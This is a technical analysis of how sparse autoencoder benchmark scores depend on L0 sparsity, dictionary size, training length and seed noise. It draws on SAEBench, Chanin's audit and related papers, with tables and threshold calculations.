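Changing L0 can change scores enough to obscure the differences between designs. The TPP score of Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents rises from 0.039 to 0.087 when L0 doubles from 80 to 160.

The gaps between designs, and sometimes their order, change with L0 too. With 16,000 latents, Matryoshka's absorption score is 0.086 above BatchTopK's at an L0 of 80, but only 0.003 above it at 160. With 65,000 latents, the lead shrinks from 0.230 to 0.063. On sparse probing with one latent, BatchTopK beats JumpReLU at an L0 of about 80 (0.765 against 0.748) but loses to it at about 160 (0.704 against 0.729). ReLU ties with Matryoshka at the lower L0 and beats it at the higher one, which fits SAEBench's finding that ReLU does best on this metric at L0 above 200.

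### Why L0 is hard to match

In designs with a sparsity penalty, a researcher who changes the dictionary size, training length or another setting also changes the sparsity (L0), even if the penalty weight stays fixed. With a weight of 0.03, Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAE had an L0 of 271 with 16,000 latents and 378 with 65,000. The larger SAE had an L0 of 304 when they trained it on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million.

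Designs that let the researcher set L0 directly can also miss the target. On Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with a target of 80 all had an L0 between 79 and 84. On Pythia-160M, the BatchTopK SAEs with the same target had an L0 of 125 with 16,000 latents and 268 with 65,000, and the other two designs overshot by similar amounts. If BatchTopK's fixed threshold is a little too low, extra latents fire on every token. A fair comparison has to use the measured L0, not the target.

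Averaging scores over a range of L0 doesn't solve the problem. To show the effect of dictionary size, Karvonen and colleagues average each design's scores over all its SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. They warn that each design's SAEs are spread differently within that range, so the averages are meant for comparing dictionary sizes, not designs.

Differences in L0 within the range can also distort comparisons between dictionary sizes. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents fall in the range, at L0 values of 84 and 163, and their autointerp scores average 0.826. Only one of the ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents does, at an L0 of 107, and it scores 0.844. The larger dictionary seems to gain 0.018, but linear interpolation between the two smaller SAEs gives about 0.835 at an L0 of 107, so about half of the gain comes from the difference in L0.

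### How a wrong L0 can produce wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained too far from it learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a simpler description of the activations and a more accurate one.

The main experiment uses synthetic data built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time, so the true L0 is 11. Some features tend to occur together, and others tend to exclude each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

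In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features with a true L0 of 2, where the first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents took on a negative amount of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

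An SAE mixes features in one latent because this lowers the reconstruction error. Take two features, A and B, with directions at right angles and strength 1. Suppose 40% of tokens contain only A, 40% contain both, 20% contain neither, and the SAE can fire only one latent per token. A latent that represents A exactly has no error on the A-only tokens, but it leaves out B on the tokens with both. The average squared error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the latent's direction combines A and B in a ratio of 3 to 2, the squared error is 0.308 on the A-only tokens and 0.077 on the tokens with both, and the average falls to 0.154.

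With 50 features, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 also had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88). Researchers who compare designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that, in a simplified SAE without bias terms, training moves away from the correct solution whenever some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use. The proof implies that its latents mix in a positive amount of the features they leave out, whatever the correlation. In the experiments, however, the SAEs mixed in nothing when the features were uncorrelated and a negative amount when the correlation was negative. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, which probably explains the difference. The proof supports the claim that a low L0 rewards mixing, but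 the experiments better show which features get mixed.

An L0 that is too low also does more lasting harm than one that is too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so the researchers estimated it indirectly from the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same features have more similar decoder directions. On the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing with 16 latents on more than 100 tasks also worked best near that point. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer SAEBench uses, the researchers estimated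 the correct L0 to be around 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

The evidence is weaker for language models than for synthetic data. In one Gemma layer, the average similarity stays almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. Although it agrees with probing, autointerp scores are best at a much lower L0 and TPP scores at a much higher one. Either some of these metrics don't measure whether an SAE has found the right features, or the best L0 depends on what the SAE is for.

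### Whether equal L0 is a fair basis

SAEBench recommends comparing SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 200. If the correct L0 for layer 12 is 200 to 250, almost all of that range is too low. Matryoshka leads within the recommended range and often loses its lead above it. The Matryoshka loss may limit the damage done by too low an L0, in which case the design would help less at an L0 of 250. The benchmark scores alone can't confirm this.

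Designs may also differ in their best L0, so their ranking can depend on the L0 at which they are compared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on 1 billion tokens at layer 12. The two designs behaved alike at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing at high L0. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent may help to avoid. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a version of JumpReLU training from Anthropic, so the result may not carry over to SAEBench's own JumpReLU SAEs.

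Experiments on synthetic data show a similar pattern. Chanin trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45 and measured how accurately their latents fired when the true features were present. Matryoshka did best at an L0 of about 25 to 30, while the other four got steadily worse as L0 rose, so any single L0 would suit some designs better than others.

The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the data with 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. A small SAE can represent only the most common features, so fewer of the features it represents are active at once. If a small and a large SAE are compared at the same L0, one may therefore be further from its best L0 than the other.

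Comparing SAEs at equal L0 is still useful for someone who reads the active latents by hand, because they can read only so many per token and want the best SAE at that number. Finding the best design overall requires comparing each design at its own best L0, which means training SAEs at L0 values below 200 and well above it.

### Larger dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered and autointerp generally rose in all seven designs as dictionary size grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

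SAEBench also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and autointerp kept improving with dictionary size, while absorption, SCR and TPP kept getting worse. All of the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so these results can't show whether Matryoshka would still be an exception at 1 million latents.

Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs allow a comparison of two dictionary sizes at nearly equal L0. Each table cell gives the score with about 16,000 latents, then the score with about 65,000. All scores are for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens.

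| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Autointerp | Absorption score | SCR, 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | about 80 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.821 → 0.831 | 0.907 → 0.750 | 0.354 → 0.261 |
| JumpReLU | about 83 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.822 → 0.813 | 0.865 → 0.729 | 0.325 → 0.255 |
| Matryoshka | about 80 | 0.985 → 0.987 | 0.849 → 0.820 | 0.993 → 0.980 | 0.459 → 0.433 |
| BatchTopK | about 160 | 0.992 → 0.992 | 0.800 → 0.792 | 0.975 → 0.923 | 0.328 → 0.202 |
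| JumpReLU | about 167 | 0.992 → 0.992 | 0.775 → 0.755 | 0.952 → 0.872 | 0.325 → 0.231 |
| Matryoshka | about 160 | 0.990 → 0.992 | 0.827 → 0.817 | 0.978 → 0.986 | 0.442 → 0.352 |

The table also shows the losses on absorption and SCR, and Matryoshka's absorption score again hardly changes. But autointerp fell in five of the six comparisons and Matryoshka's SCR score fell at both L0 values, so SAEBench's gains in autointerp and in Matryoshka's SCR score look less certain. The difference in training text (FineWeb here, the Pile in SAEBench) may explain some of the disagreement.

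Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on SCR still grows with dictionary size, because BatchTopK's score falls more than Matryoshka's. At an L0 of about 80, the lead rises from 0.105 to 0.172.

Karvonen and colleagues favour feature splitting as the explanation for the fall in SCR. On this account, a larger SAE spreads a concept such as gender over more latents, so switching off 20 of them removes less of the concept. They also consider an alternative explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE.

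To test the alternative, SAEBench compares SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents while switching off between 5 and 500 latents. According to the text, designs other than Matryoshka still did worse at the larger size, but the caption of the results chart lists ReLU as well as Matryoshka among the designs that improved. Ghosh and colleagues' scores agree with the text. With 20 latents switched off, each of their six ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents scored lower on Gemma-2-2B than every one with 16,000, so the L0 mismatch can't explain the drop for these SAEs. Their scores don't resolve the contradiction about SAEBench's own ReLU SAEs.

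### One pair of Gemma Scope SAEs

Chanin tested two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer in the same way, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000. The smaller SAE has the higher average on SCR with 10 latents (0.287 against 0.174) and on sparse probing with one latent (0.756 against 0.722). The larger one scores higher on autointerp (0.839 against 0.820) and RAVEL (0.706 against 0.696). They tie at 0.763 on sae-probes with one latent.

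A researcher could use these scores to recommend either SAE. The two versions of sparse probing measure nearly the same thing, yet only the original shows a loss. The loss may therefore come from the particular tasks in the original, which uses far fewer datasets.

The gap in SCR depends on how many latents the evaluation switches off:

| Latents switched off | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
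| SCR, 16,000 latents | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| SCR, 65,000 latents | 0.048 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |

Switching off 20 latents in the larger SAE removes the same share of the dictionary as switching off 5 in the smaller one. At that equal share, the larger SAE scores higher, 0.263 against 0.215. It also scores higher when 100 or 500 latents are switched off in each. Using the same N for both SAEs therefore explains much of the gap at small N, but perhaps not all of it, since the larger SAE's best score (0.364) is below the smaller one's (0.410).

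This result is consistent with feature splitting. Switching off a fixed number of latents puts a larger SAE at a disadvantage only if it spreads the concept over more latents. If one latent still carried the whole concept of gender, switching off ten would remove it from an SAE of any size.

A difference in L0 could also affect the comparison. Chanin measured an L0 of 124.7 for the smaller SAE, and separating the effect of size from that of sparsity would require measuring L0 for the larger one too. In Ghosh and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, halving L0 from 167 to 83 left SCR at 0.325 and raised autointerp from 0.775 to 0.822. A difference in L0 is therefore unlikely to explain the loss in SCR, but it could easily explain a gain of 0.019 in autointerp.

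### Training length

SAEBench trains every SAE on the same 500 million tokens, so SAEs with larger dictionaries use more training computation. An SAE with 65,536 latents uses about 16 times as much as one with 4,096. With the same computation as the larger SAE, the smaller one could train on about 8 billion tokens.

Training on the same number of tokens doesn't simply favour large SAEs, however, because each of their latents fires less often on average and so gets less training. At an L0 of 80, 500 million tokens produce 40 billion firings, or about 10 million per latent in the small SAE and 610,000 in the large one.

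Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at six points in training, between 0 and 500 million tokens. On many metrics, the SAEs reached most of their final score by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. The researchers caution that a small gain in score can reflect a large difference in quality, and that longer training may be worthwhile for larger dictionaries.

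Ghosh and colleagues studied the question more fully by training separate SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They say they kept the number of training steps fixed but also used each selected activation vector only once. These statements seem to conflict, because with batches of 2,048, using each vector once would give about 2,400 steps for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. The shorter runs may therefore differ from the longer ones in the number of steps as well as the amount of data.

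They conclude that reconstruction needs little data. For the BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million training tokens and 0.987 after 500 million. But the gap to a perfect score fell by more than a third, from 0.021 to 0.013.

They also describe TPP as remarkably insensitive to the amount of data because its score changes little in absolute terms. But TPP scores are close to zero to begin with, so a small absolute change can be a large relative one. For BatchTopK with 65,000 latents and the same L0, TPP fell from 0.052 to 0.019, a loss of more than 60%.

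The ranking of designs also depends on training length. The next table shows scores after 5 million and 500 million tokens for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of about 80 on Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | Autointerp | Sparse probing, one latent | Absorption score | SCR, 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.785 → 0.831 | 0.793 → 0.731 | 0.899 → 0.750 | 0.330 → 0.261 |
| JumpReLU | 0.809 → 0.813 | 0.733 → 0.718 | 0.873 → 0.729 | 0.369 → 0.255 |
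| Matryoshka | 0.772 → 0.820 | 0.756 → 0.782 | 0.925 → 0.980 | 0.399 → 0.433 |

On autointerp, JumpReLU goes from first to last. On sparse probing, BatchTopK leads after 5 million tokens and Matryoshka leads after 500 million. A researcher who screens new designs with short runs could therefore discard the design that would rank first after full training.

Matryoshka leads on absorption and SCR at both budgets, but its absorption lead over BatchTopK grows from 0.026 to 0.230, mostly because BatchTopK gets worse. Similarly, at an L0 of about 160, JumpReLU is slightly ahead of Matryoshka on SCR after 5 million tokens (0.379 against 0.368) but far behind after 500 million (0.231 against 0.352). Chanin also saw SCR fall during training and considers this a fault of the metric, so the absorption scores are more reliable evidence.

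Too little training per latent can't be the main reason larger dictionaries do worse, because the large BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had better absorption scores after 5 million tokens than after 500 million. The gap between sizes also grows with training. For BatchTopK at an L0 of about 80, the larger SAE's absorption score is 0.048 below the smaller one's after 5 million tokens and 0.157 below it after 500 million. For JumpReLU, the gap grows from 0.037 to 0.136.

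This seems to happen because longer training gives a large SAE time to develop the specific latents that absorb general ones. Dead latents could also explain it. If many latents in the short runs never fired, those SAEs were effectively smaller than their nominal size, and SAEBench's beta release had already shown that dead latents can make absorption look better than it is. The number of latents switched off can't be the explanation, since the absorption metric doesn't switch any off.

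### Which data, and which latents

Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the activation vectors an SAE learns from, random selection and farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling gave higher autointerp scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but loss recovered was lower. They attribute the trade-off to the unusually long vectors it selects, which on Gemma-2-2B were on average 19% to 29% longer than normal.

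The SAEs in this comparison also differ in sparsity. With BatchTopK, 16,000 latents, a target L0 of 80 and 50 million tokens, random selection gave an L0 of 79.7 and farthest-point sampling gave 57.6. Farthest-point sampling also gave a lower L0 in the other designs. A lower L0 tends to raise autointerp scores and reduce loss recovered even with the same training data, so sparsity could account for part of both effects. Matching the measured L0 would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of data.

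Two SAEs can have similar scores but different latents. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of each shorter run on Gemma-2-2B with those of the 500-million-token run. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. For BatchTopK, 2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For ReLU, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

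In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same position in both SAEs. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. SAEs that started from different weights might share even fewer latents. Someone who only needs good reconstruction could stop training early, but a particular latent they want to study may not still be there after a longer run.

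## How much of a score difference is seed noise

Suppose a new SAE scores 0.75 on a metric and the baseline scores 0.72. Chance can explain some or all of that gap, and it enters at three points:

- Reseed noise comes from the benchmark, which makes random choices such as which latents to sample.
- Training-seed noise comes from the random weights at the start of training.
- Checkpoint drift comes from the choice of stopping point. Scores move up and down during training, so an SAE saved a little earlier or later would have scored differently.

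Running the benchmark many times on one SAE averages out only the reseed noise. A researcher could measure that SAE's score precisely and still not know whether its design is better or its training run was lucky.

The most detailed measurements come from Chanin's May 2026 audit, which covers sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It also tests some of these metrics on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. The audit leaves out SAEBench's absorption score. Chanin is a co-author of SAEBench, and Karvonen and colleagues credit Chanin and one colleague with implementing that score.

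### Scoring the same SAE again

Chanin ran each metric five times, with different random seeds, on each of four public SAEs. Two are Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The other two are for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 latents each. He stopped the benchmark from storing activations between runs so that each run was independent. Each SAE stayed the same across its runs, so all of the spread in its scores comes from the benchmark.

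The table shows the results for the larger Gemma Scope SAE. The last column gives the smallest score gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that reseed noise alone would be unlikely to produce.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
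| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

TPP is the noisiest metric relative to its mean score. With 10 latents switched off, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.039, and even a new design that doubled the mean score would be within the noise.

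RAVEL's disentangle score has a standard deviation of 0.001, far below those of the two scores it averages, cause (0.019) and isolation (0.018). If those two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The much smaller actual value means that when one rises, the other falls by almost the same amount. This is probably because each run trains a new mask, with a slightly different balance between changing the target fact and preserving the others. The component scores still help to explain a middling average, but a gap of 0.05 between two SAEs' cause scores means little if each SAE has had only one run.

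For one-latent probing, sae-probes has much less noise than the original version on this SAE, probably because it uses more datasets and tunes its classifiers. On the Llama SAE, however, both versions have a standard deviation of 0.003.

The spread of other metrics also varies between SAEs. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation ranges from 0.007 on Llama to 0.060 on GPT-2 small. Chanin says the spread varies by up to about a factor of two across the four SAEs. That fits SCR with 10 latents, where it ranges from 0.005 to 0.009, but understates the variation in several other scores. He recommends recalculating the threshold for the specific SAE when a decision depends on it.

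For autointerp, he also tried scoring the same 1,000 latents in every run. This cut the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002 on the larger Gemma Scope SAE but made no difference on the smaller one. Sampling different latents therefore explains only part of the noise, and the language models that write and test the descriptions presumably cause the rest.

### How to calculate the smallest reliable difference

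Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a score when the same SAE is scored repeatedly. If two SAEs are each scored once, the variances add, so the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly and the SAEs were equally good, 95% of gaps would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$.

But five runs give only an estimate of $\sigma$, called $s$. The calculation therefore replaces 1.96, which comes from the normal distribution, with 2.776, which comes from the wider t-distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs):

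$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009, or 0.035. It is uncertain because the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs, and Chanin puts the true value between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For $S$ runs of each, the audit's formula is

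$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

With three runs, this gives 2.776 × 0.816, or about 2.3 standard deviations. With five, it gives 2.306 × 0.632, or about 1.5. The audit prints rounded multipliers of 1.6 and 1.0, which don't match its own formula. Three runs would give 1.6 if $\sigma$ were known exactly, and a multiplier of 1.0 requires nine runs. With the correct multipliers, the threshold for one-latent sparse probing falls from 0.035 to 0.020 with three runs of each SAE and 0.013 with five.

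The two Gemma Scope SAEs average 0.756 and 0.722 on one-latent sparse probing over five runs each. A gap of 0.034 would fall just short of the threshold for two single runs, but it is well above the reseed noise for five-run averages. The result applies only to these two SAEs on this metric. SAEs with 16,000 latents may not generally do better, because there is just one SAE of each size and a second training run might reverse the order.

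### Training the same design again

Retraining usually moves scores more than rescoring does. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained from five seeds on 50 million tokens at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one configuration, the standard deviation was 0.004 for sae-probes with one latent and 0.009 for RAVEL's disentangle score. On Chanin's two Gemma Scope SAEs, the reseed standard deviations were 0.001 for sae-probes and 0.001 to 0.003 for RAVEL. The SAEs differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough. But if 0.004 is typical, two designs with one training run each must differ by about 0.016 on sae-probes to be distinguishable from seed noise, which is four times the threshold for reseed noise.

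To measure how much this matters when tuning a design, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in $n$, the number of prefix sizes drawn at random at each training step, with $n$ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The method draws these sizes uniformly on a logarithmic scale and adds the full dictionary. A researcher might adjust $n$ in the hope of a small gain, and Chanin believes that Gemma Scope 2 samples its prefixes in the same way.

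He trained each variant from three seeds, which makes 12 SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, $k$ at 100 and 300 million training tokens. He then scored nine checkpoints from each run on 34 measures, counting each value of $k$ or N separately and including several measures of reconstruction. That gives 108 scores per measure, and he split their variance into three parts:

- $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the average scores of the four variants.
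- $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between the three runs of the same variant, averaged over the variants.
- $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance between the nine checkpoints of the same run, averaged over the runs.

The signal is the variant's share of the total:

$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
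|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

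To find out what chance alone would produce, Chanin simulated the experiment 5,000 times with random numbers in place of scores. The variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one simulation in 1,000. With the real scores, it exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 measures. Four come from SAEBench's core reconstruction tests: squared error, variance explained, the cosine similarity between an activation vector and its reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that are not dead. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score.

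But the simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, and the nine scores from one run share the same seed noise. A stricter test counts each training run as one observation. If $n$ had no effect, the variants' averages would still differ because each comes from only three runs, and $3V_{\text{variant}} / V_{\text{seed}}$ would be about 1. With four variants and three seeds, the ratio would exceed 4.07 by chance one time in 20. The published shares give a ratio of about 10 for sae-probes with one latent and 8 with five, but only 2.9 for RAVEL's disentangle score, so the evidence that RAVEL distinguishes these variants is weak. RAVEL's ranking of the variants also changed a lot from seed to seed, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for both sae-probes scores.

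A low share can also occur when the difference between variants is real, because the checkpoint part includes improvement during training, which lowers the variant's share without making the comparison less reliable. KL divergence, which measures how much the language model's predictions change when it runs on the reconstruction, has a variant share of only 0.12, but its ratio on the stricter test is about 9, and $n = 1$ did best on it from all three seeds.

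The best way to reduce the noise depends on where the variance comes from. For one-latent sparse probing, 71% comes from the training seed, so a researcher needs more training runs, and rescoring the same SAE would do little. For TPP with 10 latents, 77% comes from differences between checkpoints, so averaging the last few checkpoints of a run might help more.

### Which variant wins on each seed

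A researcher with one run of each variant would choose the variant with the highest score. On nine of the 34 measures, they would choose a different variant with each of the three seeds. These measures are one-latent sparse probing, sae-probes with 16 latents, RAVEL's cause score, SCR with 5, 10 and 50 latents, and TPP with 10, 20 and 100 latents.

Chanin found three different winners on nine of 34 measures, which is fewer than pure noise would produce. If the winner were chosen at random from four variants each time, the chance of three different winners would be 3/4 × 2/4, or about 0.38. That would produce the pattern on about 13 of 34 independent measures. He therefore presents the result as an illustration of the noise and not as separate evidence for it.

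The same variant won on all three seeds for nine of the 34 measures. If the winner were random, the chance of this would be 1/16 per measure, so noise would produce about two such measures. Many of the measures overlap, so these expected numbers are only rough, but some of the benchmark clearly responds to $n$.

Even the consistent measures have different winners. On the reconstruction measures, $n = 1$ came first on every seed, while on sae-probes with five latents, $n = 2$ did. More seeds would make each result more certain but wouldn't settle which variant to use. A variant can also come first on every seed only because its score fell the least during training, as $n = 1$ did on TPP with 500 latents.

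The audit used three seeds, the fewest that allow such a split, so the individual shares are imprecise. All 12 SAEs come from one layer of one language model, and Chanin cautions that 300 million tokens may not have been enough for them to finish improving. A larger experiment would take a lot of compute. Each of the 12 SAEs took about three hours to train on an Nvidia H100, but scoring all the checkpoints, including those from a second experiment, took an estimated 500 to 650 hours. Scoring only final checkpoints with sae-probes would take a small fraction of that time.

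### SAEs that differ more

The benchmark does better when the SAEs are less alike. In the second experiment, Chanin compared two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, with $k$ at 50 and 100 for each design. He trained all four on 1.5 billion tokens and scored 28 checkpoints of each, including the untrained starting point, which he left out of the analysis.

For each measure, he calculated a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores, and the noise is the typical jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE after removing any smooth trend. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs' average scores differ no more than a single SAE's score fluctuates between checkpoints.

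| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| TPP, 50 or 100 latents | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| SCR, 50 or more latents | 1.5 |
| TPP, 5, 10 or 500 latents | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 |

Autointerp scores change little when the same SAE is scored again, but the metric's ratio is low because these four SAEs have nearly the same score. A metric can therefore have low reseed noise and still not be useful for choosing between SAEs.

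These ratios probably make some metrics look better than they are. Each of the four SAEs comes from a single training run, so the noise estimate excludes variation between training seeds. One-latent sparse probing has a respectable ratio of 4.2 here, but training seeds were its main source of noise in the Matryoshka experiment. Half of the differences between the four SAEs are also differences in $k$, and many SAEBench metrics change strongly with L0, so a high ratio may partly reflect a metric's response to sparsity, which a researcher can measure directly.

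The measures also agree more with one another when the SAEs differ more. Among measures with a ratio of at least 1, the average rank correlation between two measures was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. In the Matryoshka experiment, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was −0.4. With only four SAEs to rank, any single correlation could be due to chance, but an average near zero over 17 measures suggests that SAEBench is little help in choosing between variants this similar, and is better suited to comparing different families of designs.

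### Two published gains

The scores that Ghosh and colleagues published make a convenient test, because some of their SAEs have the same layer and nearly the same width as Chanin's larger Gemma Scope SAE. With about 65,000 latents, an L0 of about 160 and 500 million training tokens, their Matryoshka SAE beats BatchTopK on two metrics:

| Score | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | Gap | Smallest reliable difference |
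|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.753 | 0.721 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.352 | 0.202 | 0.150 | about 0.03 |

The SCR gap is about five times the threshold, so noise from reseeding can't explain it. The probing gap is just below the threshold, so one score per SAE isn't enough to tell whether the two SAEs differ at probing.

Other scores from the same source suggest that retraining changes the one-latent probing score a good deal. In separate training runs, the BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 scored 0.732 after 5 million tokens, 0.787 after 25 million, 0.729 after 50 million and 0.765 after 500 million. More data is unlikely to raise the score by 0.055, lower it by about as much and then raise it again, so much of this variation is probably noise.

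A lead that repeats across comparisons can still be evidence of a real advantage. At an L0 of about 160, the larger Matryoshka SAE scores 0.032 to 0.042 higher than BatchTopK on one-latent probing at all four training lengths. But these may not be four independent tests, because the runs may share starting weights and the benchmark's random choices. Even a real advantage may not extend to other settings, since at an L0 of about 80 the ranking reverses with longer training.

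*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller gap when it keeps a TopK SAE fixed and adjusts the language model around it. The one-latent probing scores with and without the adjustment are 0.760 and 0.732, not necessarily in that order, which is a gap of 0.028. The gap shrinks to 0.001 with two latents and disappears with five. This pattern is consistent with noise in the one-latent score. However, the spread on the smaller Gemma Scope SAE implies a threshold of only 0.016, which this gap would exceed. When a result lies between the two thresholds, the only sound way to judge it is to measure the noise for the SAE being tested.

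### The latents change too

The latents change much more with the training seed than the scores do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, by encoder direction and by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, which Ghosh and colleagues later used, only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

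Training more SAEs kept producing new latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it fired. Its nearest available partner in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only the second SAE might conclude that the language model lacks this concept.

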